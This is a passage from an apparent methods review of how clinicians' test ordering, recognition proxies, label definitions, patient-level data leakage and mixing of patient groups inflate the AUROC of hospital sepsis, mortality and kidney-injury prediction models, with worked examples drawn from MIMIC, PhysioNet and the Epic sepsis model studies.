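Adding the indicators to the laboratory values also improved predictions, but the paper is inconsistent about how much. Its abstract reports a maximum AUROC gain of 0.043, while its results section reports an average gain of 0.051. When Sharafoddini and colleagues used a procedure called LASSO to select the most useful inputs, indicators made up more than 40% of those selected on the first two days and more than 60% on the third. They attribute the rise to ICU practice, in which nearly everyone gets the same tests on the first day and doctors later choose tests based on what they think about the patient. Although the indicators' share rose, the overall AUROC fell over the same three days, from about 0.79 to 0.74 for 30-day mortality.

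A much larger study, *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021), used billing data from 42.9 million admissions of more than a day to 973 American hospitals. The data listed every item charged on the first calendar day but contained no laboratory results, vital signs or notes. A recurrent network used these charges, the patient's demographic details and the circumstances of admission to predict death in hospital (AUROC 0.89), a long stay (0.82) and readmission within 30 days (0.71).

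They compared these figures with a benchmark that Rajkomar and colleagues published in 2018 from complete electronic records, including results and doctors' notes. That benchmark reached 0.95, 0.86 and 0.77. The charges model was at a disadvantage because it had no reliable order of events within the day, and if a patient arrived at 11:30 pm it had half an hour of data, while the benchmark had a full 24 hours. But the two models scored different patients in different hospitals, so the gap of 0.06 for mortality doesn't measure what the results and notes add.

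The bills also hold much more than the measurement pattern. In one example, the first-day charges of a patient with a heart attack include two troponin tests, an ECG and a lactate, but also aspirin, heparin, a diuretic and a bed with heart monitoring. A reader can tell from that list roughly what the doctors thought was wrong and how they were treating it. The 0.89 is therefore a baseline for everything the staff did, including ordering tests. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues call this kind of prediction looking over the clinician's shoulder. They argue that a model meant to guide decisions about individual patients should beat such a baseline, because otherwise its predictions may only reflect what the doctors already suspected.

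Diagnosis also mattered. A network trained only on heart attack patients predicted their outcomes better than one trained on all admissions. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest that the same order can mean different things in different illnesses, and that departures from usual care become informative once a doctor has made the diagnosis.

A 2026 preprint on test ordering in MIMIC-IV allows a fairer comparison, because it trained models with and without values on the same admissions. The data cover 305,732 hospital admissions, only a fifth of which included time in an ICU. The models were LightGBM, and the test set had 45,805 admissions with 1,088 deaths (readmission used slightly fewer admissions):

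| Outcome | Ordering patterns | Laboratory and vital sign values | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death in hospital | 0.905 | 0.932 | 0.934 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.702 | 0.705 | 0.705 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.835 | 0.882 | 0.888 |
| Sepsis | 0.912 | 0.924 | 0.926 |

Models using only ordering patterns scored within 0.03 of models using the values for every outcome except acute kidney injury. That exception makes sense because doctors diagnose acute kidney injury largely from a rise in creatinine, which the values show and the ordering patterns don't. With logistic regression instead of LightGBM, ordering patterns scored slightly higher than the values for sepsis (0.902 versus 0.897). The result also doesn't depend on night admissions or chronic illness. For death in hospital, ordering patterns scored 0.901 for patients admitted by day, 0.916 for those admitted at night,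 and 0.912 for patients with no recorded chronic disease.

The gap between 0.905 here and 0.68 in Sharafoddini and colleagues' study is probably due more to the patients than to the richer inputs. Most patients in a general hospital are in no danger of dying and have few tests, which makes them easy to tell apart from the critically ill. Nearly everyone in an ICU has many tests, so the list of tests separates those patients less well.

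### Sepsis prediction from the clock

Time in hospital can be a strong predictor by itself. In *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, Hendel (2026) used the PhysioNet 2019 sepsis data to predict, at each hour of an ICU stay, whether the record would show the onset of sepsis within the next 12 hours. Hendel counted how many times staff had measured each variable in the last six hours. None of the test patients were in the training data.

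| Inputs | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Current values and counts, without the hour of stay | 0.681 |
| Hour of stay alone | 0.728 |
| Carried-forward values and counts, without the hour of stay | 0.732 |
| Hour of stay and counts | 0.761 |
| Hour of stay, counts and current values | 0.779 |

A model given only the patient's time in the ICU did better than one given the current vital signs, laboratory results and counts. Adding the current values to time in the ICU and the counts raised the AUROC by 0.018 (range 0.008 to 0.026). The time-only model also did better than the unfilled values within each of the two hospital systems, where it scored 0.730 and 0.771, so a difference between the hospitals cannot explain the result.

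Two features of the design probably make the clinical values look less predictive than they are. First, the 0.018 gain comes only from values measured in the current hour, when most laboratory cells are empty. It excludes a creatinine from three hours earlier, which a doctor would take into account. Second, Hendel counted an hour as negative only if the record continued for another 12 hours, since otherwise nobody could know whether sepsis followed. A patient who leaves after 40 hours without sepsis therefore contributes no negative hours after hour 28, while a patient whose sepsis begins at hour 40 contributes positive hours up to hour 39. The rule is sensible, but it makes late hours more often positive, which gives an advantage to a model that uses elapsed time.

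On these data, the hour and a few measurement counts predict sepsis with an AUROC above 0.75. An AUROC of 0.75 is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a sepsis model detects early infection.

### Carry-forward and the recognition of patients

Carried-forward values can also inflate a score in another way if the same patient appears in both the training and the test data. An hourly dataset has dozens of rows per patient, so if the researcher assigns rows to training and test at random, most test patients will also have rows in the training data.

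Suppose a patient's potassium, creatinine and albumin stay at 4.3, 1.7 and 2.9 from hour 20 to hour 30 after missing values are filled in, and sepsis begins at hour 33. Hours 22 and 24 have the same three values, and both are labelled positive because they fall within 12 hours of onset. If hour 22 is in the training data and hour 24 is in the test data, a model can classify hour 24 correctly by matching these values, without having learned anything about infection. Matching them would not help it predict sepsis in a new patient.

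Hendel measured the size of this effect by running an experiment 200 times, each time with all 2,506 eligible sepsis stays and a sample of 4,000 stays without sepsis. One model was trained partly on other hours from the test patients, and a second was trained only on different patients. Both had equal numbers of positive and negative training rows, and both were tested on the same hours. The inputs included the counts in every run.

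| How gaps were filled | Shared patients | Separate patients | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carry-forward without limit | 0.887 | 0.740 | 0.147 |
| Carry-forward for up to six hours | 0.816 | 0.706 | 0.110 |
| Regression estimate from the patient's data | 0.808 | 0.734 | 0.074 |
| Average of the training data | 0.725 | 0.693 | 0.032 |
| Left unfilled | 0.724 | 0.694 | 0.031 |

Unlimited carry-forward appears to be 0.163 better than leaving the gaps unfilled when the training and test sets share patients, but only 0.046 better when they don't. Carry-forward is useful, but splitting the rows at random exaggerates its benefit more than threefold. A random split can also lead a researcher to choose the wrong method, because unlimited carry-forward outperforms the regression estimate by 0.079 when patients are shared, while the two perform almost equally well when patients are separate.

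The same thing happened in the PhysioNet 2012 data, where the outcome was death in hospital. Carry-forward led by 0.150 with shared patients and by 0.068 with separate ones. The two datasets share a source hospital, so this comparison tests whether the result holds for a second outcome more than whether it holds at other hospitals.

To check that recognition is the cause, Hendel trained a separate classifier, using only patients without sepsis, to tell whether two records came from the same patient. It compared one hour with a later hour, either from the same stay or from another patient at the same point in their stay. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.916 with unfilled values and counts, and 0.993 with carry-forward. Counts alone gave 0.879, slightly more than the 0.850 from unfilled values alone, so how often staff measure each variable is highly characteristic of the patient.

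Patients of the same type share much of that signature, though. When the other patient was chosen from the five most similar ones available, the score fell to 0.685 for counts and to 0.790 for unfilled values with counts. Carry-forward still scored 0.977, because similar patients rarely have exactly the same sequence of old results.

A model's ability to recognise a patient does not always inflate its measured performance. Hendel also trained models using only those earlier hours from each test patient whose 12-hour outcome was already known at the time of prediction. Including the same patients in training and testing then gave no advantage (−0.007 with carry-forward). One reason is that sepsis had not yet begun, so all of these hours had negative labels. A hospital that updates its model during a patient's stay would have the same restriction on that patient's data. If a model will be used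 on new patients, researchers need to keep all of each patient's rows in either the training set or the test set, however missing values are filled.

### A preregistered study that found little effect

If the staff's behaviour supplied most of the signal, a model should perform much worse without it. Researchers tested this prediction in a preregistered sepsis study from 2026. They published their hypothesis and thresholds in March, before they had access to the data. They hypothesised that sepsis models mainly learn *care intensity*, meaning how much staff do for patients they already suspect of being ill.

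The hypothesis failed all four of its criteria in the main analysis, which used 65,241 adult ICU stays from MIMIC-IV. Biological features predicted sepsis, as defined by Sepsis-3, with an AUROC of 0.901. Removing the care-intensity features lowered the AUROC by only 0.003. A logistic regression on care intensity alone reached 0.660, below the planned threshold of 0.70. XGBoost, a more flexible model, reached 0.729, but it was not the planned main test.

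In eICU, with 136,864 stays from hospitals across the United States, the same removal lowered performance by 0.076. This analysis was exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the main one. The study suggests that care intensity matters more in community hospitals than in a large academic centre. If staff in the Boston ICU monitor everyone closely, a model has less variation in care to learn from.

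The difference of 0.003 after removing the care-intensity features is compatible with the strong performance of baselines that don't use measured values. It means that the remaining features could replace whatever the care-intensity features had contributed. The remaining features may still include part of the measurement pattern, because the presence of a biological value shows that somebody measured it. Sepsis-3 also requires evidence of organ dysfunction, which the study's biological features probably reflect directly, and this favours models that use measured values.

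The study itself is also open to some doubt. A web page titled *Paper library* lists a preregistered sepsis study with 286,510 ICU encounters, the same total as the four datasets in the study above. But the listing attributes them to MIMIC-IV and eICU alone, gives a registration date in January, and includes the conclusion that the leading benchmarks measure hospital coding practice more than biological sepsis. The numbers conflict less than the conclusions. In the listing, models of Sepsis-3 fell to 0.68 without key biological features, which is close to the 0.660 from care intensity alone. If both texts describe the same work, its conclusion changed between them, and another group needs to confirm the figures of 0.003 and 0.076.

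### Overlap and use

The AUROC of a baseline that uses no measured values does not show what share of a full model's performance comes from the pattern of measurement. In the ordering preprint, ordering patterns alone predicted death with an AUROC of 0.905, values alone reached 0.932, and the combined model reached 0.934. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, ordering patterns reach 93% of the combined model's performance and values reach more than 99%. These shares add up to over 190% because the two sets of inputs mostly contain the same information, since doctors order tests in response to the condition that the values describe.

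An invented example shows why the scores are not enough to determine what the full model uses. Suppose doctors in one ICU order a lactate test for every patient whose systolic blood pressure falls below 90 mmHg, and for nobody else. A model that flags patients with a pressure below 90 and a model that flags patients with a lactate order would flag the same people and have the same AUROC. A third model that receives both inputs could rely on either or both, and its AUROC would still be the same. If the ICU then starts testing everyone's lactate on arrival, a model that relied on pressure would flag the same patients as before, while one that relied on the order would flag every patient.

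A strong baseline therefore shows that a high AUROC is possible without physiology, but not that the full model ignores physiology. Similarly, a small loss in performance after retraining without the care-intensity features, like the 0.003 in MIMIC-IV, shows that the model can do without them, but the original model may still have used them heavily.

One way to find out what a trained model uses is to change one input, for example by adding a lactate order, and see whether the predicted risk changes. Another is *attribution*, which divides each prediction among the inputs that produced it. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* applied attribution to an ICU model that warns of deterioration within 12 hours. In 42% of the periods with an alert, the most influential input was a piece of metadata, usually the time since admission to the ICU. In another 23%,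 it was a missingness indicator, nearly always the absence of a lactate result. A measurement of the patient was therefore the most influential input in at most 35% of the periods with an alert.

In the ordering preprint's combined sepsis model, ordering patterns received 41% of the total attribution among patients with abnormal values and intensive testing, while the values themselves received 30%. Among patients with normal values and little testing, ordering patterns received 18%. These shares are uncertain because the inputs overlap so much that two models with identical predictions can divide the attribution differently between an order and its result.

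## How clinicians' suspicion enters the inputs and the outcome labels

Whether a model should rely on doctors' orders depends on when the hospital needs the prediction. A sepsis warning is most useful before staff suspect sepsis and order tests for it. Suspicion also affects the outcome labels researchers use to score a model, because a patient usually counts as a case of sepsis or kidney injury only if someone ordered the tests that show it.

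### Lactate orders and discharge codes

Suppose a patient on a ward becomes confused and starts breathing fast. A doctor orders a lactate test at 13:00, a model raises the patient's sepsis risk at 13:20, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 18:00. The order was already in the record when the model made its prediction, so the model used no information from the future. Its warning came 4 hours and 40 minutes before the patient met the criteria, but 20 minutes after the doctor had thought of sepsis.

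*Temporal leakage* is a different problem, in which the inputs include information that did not exist at the time of prediction. Diagnosis codes are a common source, because hospitals finalise them after the patient has left or died. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used these codes alone to predict death in hospital for 180,640 patients in MIMIC-IV. Their three models reached AUROCs of 0.971 to 0.976, better than published models that also used the rest of the record. The most predictive codes included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues also reviewed 92 studies that used MIMIC to predict an outcome of the same admission. Of these, 37 had such codes among their inputs, although researchers can read in the database's documentation that coders assign them after discharge.

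Researchers can prevent temporal leakage by giving the model only the entries that were visible at the time of prediction. This removes the code for brain death but keeps the lactate order, which is legitimate information and may help rank patients whom staff are already investigating. The order becomes misleading only when someone takes the resulting AUROC as evidence that the model would have identified the patient before the doctor did.

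### The Epic sepsis model before treatment

To find out whether a model identifies an illness before the staff suspect it, researchers need to know when that suspicion began. Records rarely show this time, so researchers use a *recognition proxy*, a recorded act that they take to mark the start of suspicion. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, used the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

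They evaluated the original sepsis model from Epic Systems, a company whose record software many American hospitals use. It is a logistic regression that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and antibiotics are among its inputs. The data covered 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them (4.9%) with sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of the four orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. Kamran and colleagues took the highest score in each hospitalisation up to a cut-off, and tried three cut-offs:

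| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first recognition proxy | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the earliest cut-off, about 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, the same as among all patients, so an alert did not change the probability that a patient had sepsis. The three AUROCs also cover a wider range than the 0.47 to 0.83 that *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports for this model across external validations. The choice of which predictions to include can therefore affect the AUROC as much as the choice of hospital.

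The AUROC also depended on the choice of proxy. It was 0.53 for predictions before the first blood culture order and 0.61 for those before the first order for fluids. Only 29% of septic patients had an order for fluids, typically at about the time they met the criteria, so the fluids cut-off removed few predictions.

### Why the drop is not the clinicians' share

The AUROC fell by 0.15 when Kamran and colleagues excluded predictions made after recognition. An earlier cut-off also changes several other things, so the drop does not measure how much the doctors' orders contributed.

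Septic patients had less data on record at the first proxy than when they met the criteria, with a median of 22 orders compared with 79. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a second model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, with no orders from the current stay. Its AUROC still fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUROC fell by 0.06 more than that, and this difference is a better guide than its total loss to how much the model depended on orders. It is still a rough guide, because nurses may also check vital signs more closely when they are worried.

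Using each patient's highest score also tends to give patients with longer records higher scores, because they have more chances to reach a high score by chance alone. Septic patients met the criteria after a median of five hours, while patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours. If the scores were independent random numbers, a patient with k predictions would outscore one with n predictions with probability k ÷ (k + n). At three predictions an hour, a septic patient would outscore a patient without sepsis with probability 15 ÷ (15 + 258), or about 0.05, compared with 0.5 if their records were equally long. Real scores change slowly, so the effect is much weaker, but it can push an AUROC below 0.5 even if the model is not misleading. An earlier cut-off makes this worse unless it shortens the other patients' records in proportion.

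The cut-off can also change which patients remain in the analysis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran Epic's updated model at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing its scores to clinicians. Using only predictions made before the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75 but raised the AUPRC from 0.24 to 0.38. A model that ranks patients worse would normally have a lower AUPRC too. The AUPRC rose most likely because patients without a lactate order dropped out of the analysis. Of the 198,494 hospital visits, 68% ended in the emergency department, and only 0.3% of those involved sepsis. Removing many of these visits would raise the event rate, and therefore the AUPRC, and the remaining patients would be harder to tell apart. The 0.14 drop in AUROC therefore probably reflects both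 a loss of information and a change in case mix.

A fairer test would score the same patients at the same hours twice, once with the orders among the inputs and once without.

### The updated Epic model

Epic released its updated sepsis model in 2022. The model combines many decision trees, and each hospital adapts it to its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. As a proxy for when clinicians recognized sepsis, the study used the time of the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. If none came before the patient met the sepsis criteria, it used the time the criteria were met.

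| Health system | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before recognition | Median warning before recognition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 hours |

The range fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Wong and colleagues also scored the original model on the same patients, and the updated model did better at every site, both before patients met the sepsis criteria and before clinicians recognized sepsis. The improvement is therefore real, but comparing 0.80 with the 0.47 that Kamran and colleagues found at Michigan overstates it, because the two studies defined sepsis differently.

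Wong and colleagues used Sepsis-3, which requires organ dysfunction and a suspected infection. They counted an infection as suspected only if staff had taken a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. Because the definition includes these actions, the first order may come close to the time when the sepsis criteria are met. At Michigan, the median warning came 7.3 hours before the criteria were met and 7.1 hours before recognition, so the earlier cut-off made little difference for a typical patient whom the model flagged correctly.

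The same overlap affects the results from Mass General Brigham. Dutta and colleagues found no drop in performance for Sepsis-3 when they used only predictions made before the first culture or antibiotic order. But they dated the onset of Sepsis-3 from the culture or the antibiotics, so their main analysis had already excluded nearly all later predictions. They conclude that performance before recognition did not fall significantly under any definition of sepsis, which seems inconsistent with their lactate result.

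The updated model was also sending alerts during the study by Wong and colleagues. An alert could have prompted a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and the patient would then have been recorded as a sepsis case and the alert counted as correct. This effect was probably small, because sepsis rates stayed the same after the hospitals introduced the model, and they had already been using alerts from the original one. The exclusion of 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site is a larger gap in the evidence. These cases were excluded because the patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available.

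### Separating prediction from recognition

Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, propose a general framework for these problems. They ask developers to state at what stage of care a model will be used, and then to check whether the information its performance depends on is available at that stage. Checking timestamps reveals temporal leakage, but not whether clinicians' judgement has entered the inputs or the definition of the outcome, or whether treatment changed the outcome. If a patient gets antibiotics early and therefore never develops sepsis, a warning that was right at the time counts as a false alarm.

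Yang and colleagues group recognition proxies into four kinds:

| Proxy | Example | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written suspicion | "Suspected bile leak" in a ward-round note | Staff may write it late or not at all |
| Investigation | Blood culture, lactate, unplanned scan | May be routine screening |
| Treatment | Antibiotics, fluids, transfer to the ICU | Usually comes after suspicion |
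| Documentation | Diagnosis code, complication register | May come days later |

Using a later proxy for the start of clinical suspicion makes the model's predictions seem to come earlier, so the recommendation is to choose a proxy before the analysis and repeat the analysis with plausible alternatives. Even the earliest proxy shows only when someone acted, not when someone first became worried.

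They also derive how much an order reveals. Suppose the doctor's concern is the only link between the patient's illness and the order. Let b₁ and b₀ be the probabilities that the doctor is concerned when the patient is ill and when the patient is well. Let q₁ and q₀ be the probabilities of an order when the doctor is concerned and when not. Then

P(order | ill) − P(order | well) = (q₁ − q₀) × (b₁ − b₀)

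If doctors suspect illness in 80% of ill patients (b₁ = 0.8) and 20% of well patients (b₀ = 0.2), and order the test for 90% of the patients they suspect are ill (q₁ = 0.9) and 30% of the others (q₀ = 0.3), then 78% of ill patients and 42% of well patients have an order. If a protocol requires the test for everyone, q₁ equals q₀ and an order carries no information about illness. When illness affects orders only through the doctor's suspicion, an order can improve a model's prediction but gives the doctor no new information.

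A long lead time does not settle whether the model was first. It has two parts:

time from alert to event = time from alert to recognition + time from recognition to event

In the invented ward case, the alert came 280 minutes before the patient met the sepsis criteria but 20 minutes after clinicians recognized sepsis. Yang and colleagues prove that a model can have a perfect AUROC and alert arbitrarily long before the recorded event even when every alert comes after recognition.

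One proposal uses three tests for the stronger claim that a model recognised a patient's deterioration before the staff did. First, reviewers read the record as it stood at successive times, without seeing later care, the outcome or the model's output, and judge whether the patient had departed from the expected course. Second, the researcher compares the model's predictions with those judgements and counts its false alerts. Third, the researcher compares the timing of the alerts with the reviewers' judgements and with a proxy for staff recognition, such as a test order. Suppose the reviewers see no departure at 06:00 and a clear one at 10:00, and a doctor orders a lactate at 15:00. An alert at 12:00 is evidence that the model recognised the problem three hours before the lactate order. An alert at 05:00 is a forecast of a change not yet visible, one at 08:00 is ambiguous, and one at 16:00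 is late.

Yang and colleagues proposed the framework but did not test it on patient data. A first test would be expensive, and reviewers may disagree about what counts as a departure. But the claim that a model reaches a diagnosis before clinicians do needs a reference of this kind, because the recorded diagnosis partly depends on when the clinicians acted.

### When an untested patient counts as healthy

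Researchers often label patients by their test results and record anyone without a test as not having the disease. In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) write this label as y × t, where y is 1 if the patient has the disease and t is 1 if someone tested for it. The formula assumes the test is always accurate.

If the decision to test depends only on information x in the record, then

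P(recorded case | x) = P(disease | x) × P(test | x)

If two patients each have a 20% risk of disease, but the first has a 90% chance of being tested and the second a 30% chance, their chances of being recorded as cases are 18% and 6%. A model that fits the labels well will rank the first patient above the second, although they are equally likely to be ill.

Kidney injury is a good example because its main sign, a rise in creatinine, can be seen only with at least two results. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 10% of whom have kidney injury, and how often staff test creatinine depends on the ward's custom, not on the patient's kidney function. Suppose also that two or three tests per patient detect half of the injuries, and four or more detect all of them.

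| Creatinine tests | Patients | With kidney injury | Recorded as cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 or 1 | 400 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 or 3 | 300 | 30 | 15 |
| 4 or more | 300 | 30 | 30 |

Suppose a model's only input is which of the three rows a patient is in, and it gives higher scores to rows with more tests. Its AUROC for the actual disease is 0.50, because every row has the same share of injured patients. Its AUROC for the recorded label is 0.76. There are 45 recorded cases and 955 non-cases, which make 42,975 pairs. A pair counts as one point if the case scores higher and half a point if the two tie. Each of the 30 cases in the bottom row outscores 685 non-cases and ties with 270, which gives 30 × 820 = 24,600 points. Each of the 15 cases in the middle row outscores 400 and ties with 285, which gives 15 × 542.5 = 8,137.5 points. The AUROC is the total divided by the number of pairs, or 32,737.5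 ÷ 42,975 = 0.76.

A model that perfectly identified the patients with kidney injury would have an AUROC of 0.97 against the recorded labels, because 55 injured patients are labeled as healthy. Its AUROC would rise above 0.99 if it also ranked injured patients with more tests higher. Training on these labels therefore rewards a model for learning who gets tested.

A real model uses only past tests, so the effect occurs only if patients who have been tested often are also tested more later, as they usually are. Hendel's experiment showed how characteristic of a patient measurement counts are. In MIMIC-IV, ordering patterns alone predicted acute kidney injury with an AUROC of 0.835, and some of that performance may have come from this effect.

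Sepsis labels depend on clinicians even more directly. Under the version of Sepsis-3 that Wong and colleagues used, a septic patient counted as a case only if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics. A warning about a septic patient who did not receive both would have counted as a false alarm, even though such patients could have benefited most from a warning.

The definition of sepsis also changes the measured AUROC. Dutta and colleagues compared one set of predictions for the same visits against three common definitions. Sepsis-3 gave 5,832 cases and an AUROC of 0.89. A surveillance definition that requires sustained antibiotic treatment gave 3,881 cases and an AUROC of 0.85. A definition from an American quality measure, which dates onset from abnormal vital signs or blood counts together with organ dysfunction, gave 2,366 cases and an AUROC of 0.94.

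### Late tests and late onset times

Tests also determine when a recorded illness begins. In *The impact of laboratory data missingness on sepsis diagnosis timeliness*, Lam, Boussina and colleagues (2024) studied 5,985 sepsis patients at two San Diego hospitals. They compared when staff first suspected sepsis, marked by cultures and antibiotics, with when the record first showed organ failure. They also counted how many of five laboratory tests for organ failure were missing in the six hours before suspicion.

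| Unit | Organ failure recorded after suspicion | Tests missing, organ failure recorded first | Tests missing, suspicion first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency department | 48.7% | 2.83 of 5 | 4.23 of 5 |
| Wards | 30.8% | 3.38 of 5 | 4.04 of 5 |
| ICU | 14.4% | 3.19 of 5 | 3.98 of 5 |

Lam and colleagues conclude that earlier testing might lead to earlier diagnosis. Several of them work for or co-founded a company that develops sepsis software, and they plan a system that orders such tests automatically. Their data cannot show whether the patients' organs were already failing before the first test. Some patients may have deteriorated later, and an earlier test would have been normal for them.

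Recorded onset often follows suspicion. If a study includes every prediction up to the recorded onset, a model can get credit for alerts it raised after staff had begun to act. Among patients for whom suspicion came first, organ failure appeared in the record a median of 1.7 hours after suspicion in the emergency department and 6.8 hours after it on the wards. Kidney injury has a further delay because, as Yang and colleagues point out, creatinine can take hours to days to rise after the kidneys begin to fail. Frequent testing can shorten the wait for a result but not this biological lag.

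### Unequal testing between groups

Chang and colleagues use *disparate censorship* to mean a difference in testing rates between groups of patients, and *undertesting* to mean that patients in one group are less likely to be tested than equally ill patients in another. In MIMIC-IV, they found significantly lower testing rates for Black patients than for white patients for several common tests, including blood cultures and the metabolic panel that contains creatinine. The groups may have differed in how ill they were, so this does not prove undertesting. If Black patients were undertested, the labels miss more sepsis and kidney injury among them than among white patients, and a model trained on those labels may underestimate Black patients' risk.

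If doctors test everyone above a certain level of risk, the cases they miss are the ones with the lowest risk, and a model trained on the resulting labels can still rank patients correctly. In simulations by Chang and colleagues, undertesting the lower-risk group barely changed the gap in AUROC between the groups, and the gap never exceeded 0.01. Undertesting the higher-risk group produced a much larger gap, because that group had most of the cases to miss.

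### Using only tested patients

Dropping untested patients avoids false negative labels, but doctors choose whom to test partly from information that is not in the model's inputs, such as how a patient describes the pain. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studies models that detect signs of a blocked heart artery in an electrocardiogram (ECG) and shows that this selection can reverse a model's ranking of untested patients.

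Suppose 5% of patients with a normal ECG and 5% of those with an abnormal ECG have a form of heart disease that the ECG doesn't show. Another 30% of patients with an abnormal ECG have a form that it does show. Doctors test 90% of patients with an abnormal ECG. Among patients with a normal ECG, they test 80% of those with the hidden disease, because of their symptoms, and 5% of the rest.

| | Diseased among tested patients | Diseased among untested patients |
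| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal ECG | 46% | 1% |
| Abnormal ECG | 35% | 35% |

A model trained on tested patients would correctly learn that a normal ECG means higher risk in this group. If it were applied to untested patients, it would rank their risk in reverse order.

Something similar happened in real data from an American emergency department. Three ECG models were trained to predict which patients would need a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. Among patients who had an invasive heart test, the models' AUROCs were 0.740 to 0.770. Among untested patients, their AUROCs for predicting death or other serious heart events within 30 days were 0.381 to 0.478. The drop is hard to interpret because the outcomes differ, since nobody knows which untested patients had blocked arteries. But values below 0.5 mean that patients with higher scores tended to have fewer events. Models trained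 on forms of heart disease that show clearly on an ECG did better, with AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.709, while one trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, had an AUROC of 0.310.

*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) proposes a method that learns from both tested and untested patients. It first trains a disease model on tested patients and uses it to estimate the probability of disease in untested ones. A second model estimates each patient's chance of being tested. The method then retrains the disease model so that its predictions agree with those disease estimates, and so that the predicted probability of disease multiplied by the chance of being tested agrees with the recorded labels. It repeats these steps until the predictions converge.

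The method reduced performance differences between groups while keeping a competitive AUROC, both in simulations and in a sepsis task with real patient records and simulated testing policies. But it assumes that the record contains everything that affects both the disease and the decision to test. If doctors act on symptoms that nobody recorded, as in the ECG example, the first disease model already has the wrong ranking. The method also cannot learn about patients whom doctors would never test. To check a model on untested patients, researchers need an outcome that does not depend on the test, or a sample of patients whom staff test regardless of suspicion.

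## How differences between patient groups raise the AUROC

A model's AUROC depends on which patients are in the test set, even if every label is correct and the model uses only physiology. A test set that combines high-risk and low-risk groups contains many pairs of patients that are easy to order, so a model can have a good AUROC without being able to rank patients within either group. Within a single group, a model that predicts risk correctly has a higher AUROC when the patients' risks are more widely spread.

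### Pairs from different groups

A *stratum* is a subgroup of records that the researcher defines before scoring, such as one hospital's patients or the records with a given level of missingness. The *pooled AUROC* is calculated from all strata together, so it includes pairs of patients from different strata.

Let P and N be the total numbers of patients with and without the event, and let P_g and N_g be the same numbers within stratum g. Let A_gh be the AUROC for events in g against non-events in h. Each pair takes its event from one stratum and its non-event from one stratum, so the pooled AUROC is an average of the A_gh values, weighted by how many pairs each one covers:

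pooled AUROC = Σ_g Σ_h [(P_g × N_h) ÷ (P × N)] × A_gh

Kallus and Zhou published this formula in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019), and Chang and colleagues wrote it out for two groups in 2022. Sudjianto and Liu also prove it in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025), although they describe it as new.

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 patients, with event rates of 20% and 2%. A score gives everyone in the high-risk group a 1 and everyone in the low-risk group a 0.

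| Event from | Non-event from | Pairs | Share of pairs | A_gh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk group | High-risk group | 200 × 800 = 160,000 | 40.9% | 0.5 |
| High-risk group | Low-risk group | 200 × 980 = 196,000 | 50.1% | 1 |
| Low-risk group | High-risk group | 20 × 800 = 16,000 | 4.1% | 0 |
| Low-risk group | Low-risk group | 20 × 980 = 19,600 | 5.0% | 0.5 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.409 × 0.5 + 0.501 × 1 + 0.041 × 0 + 0.050 × 0.5 = 0.730. The score cannot distinguish patients within either group, because they all tie. The pooled AUROC is still above 0.5 because half of all pairs consist of an event in the high-risk group and a non-event in the low-risk group, while only 4% consist of the reverse. If the score ranked the low-risk group higher, the pooled AUROC would be 0.270.

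Hendel's sepsis model that used only the hour of the stay, with an AUROC of 0.728, works the same way. It gives all patients at the same hour the same score, so its whole performance comes from comparing patients at different hours.

Mixing the groups also raises the AUROC of a model that can partly distinguish patients with and without the event within each group. Suppose a calibrated model has an AUROC of 0.70 in both groups, and its log-odds are normally distributed with the same spread among patients with and without the event. It then correctly orders 99.8% of the pairs in the second row of the table and 3% of those in the third, and its pooled AUROC is 0.82.

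### Pneumonia at two hospitals

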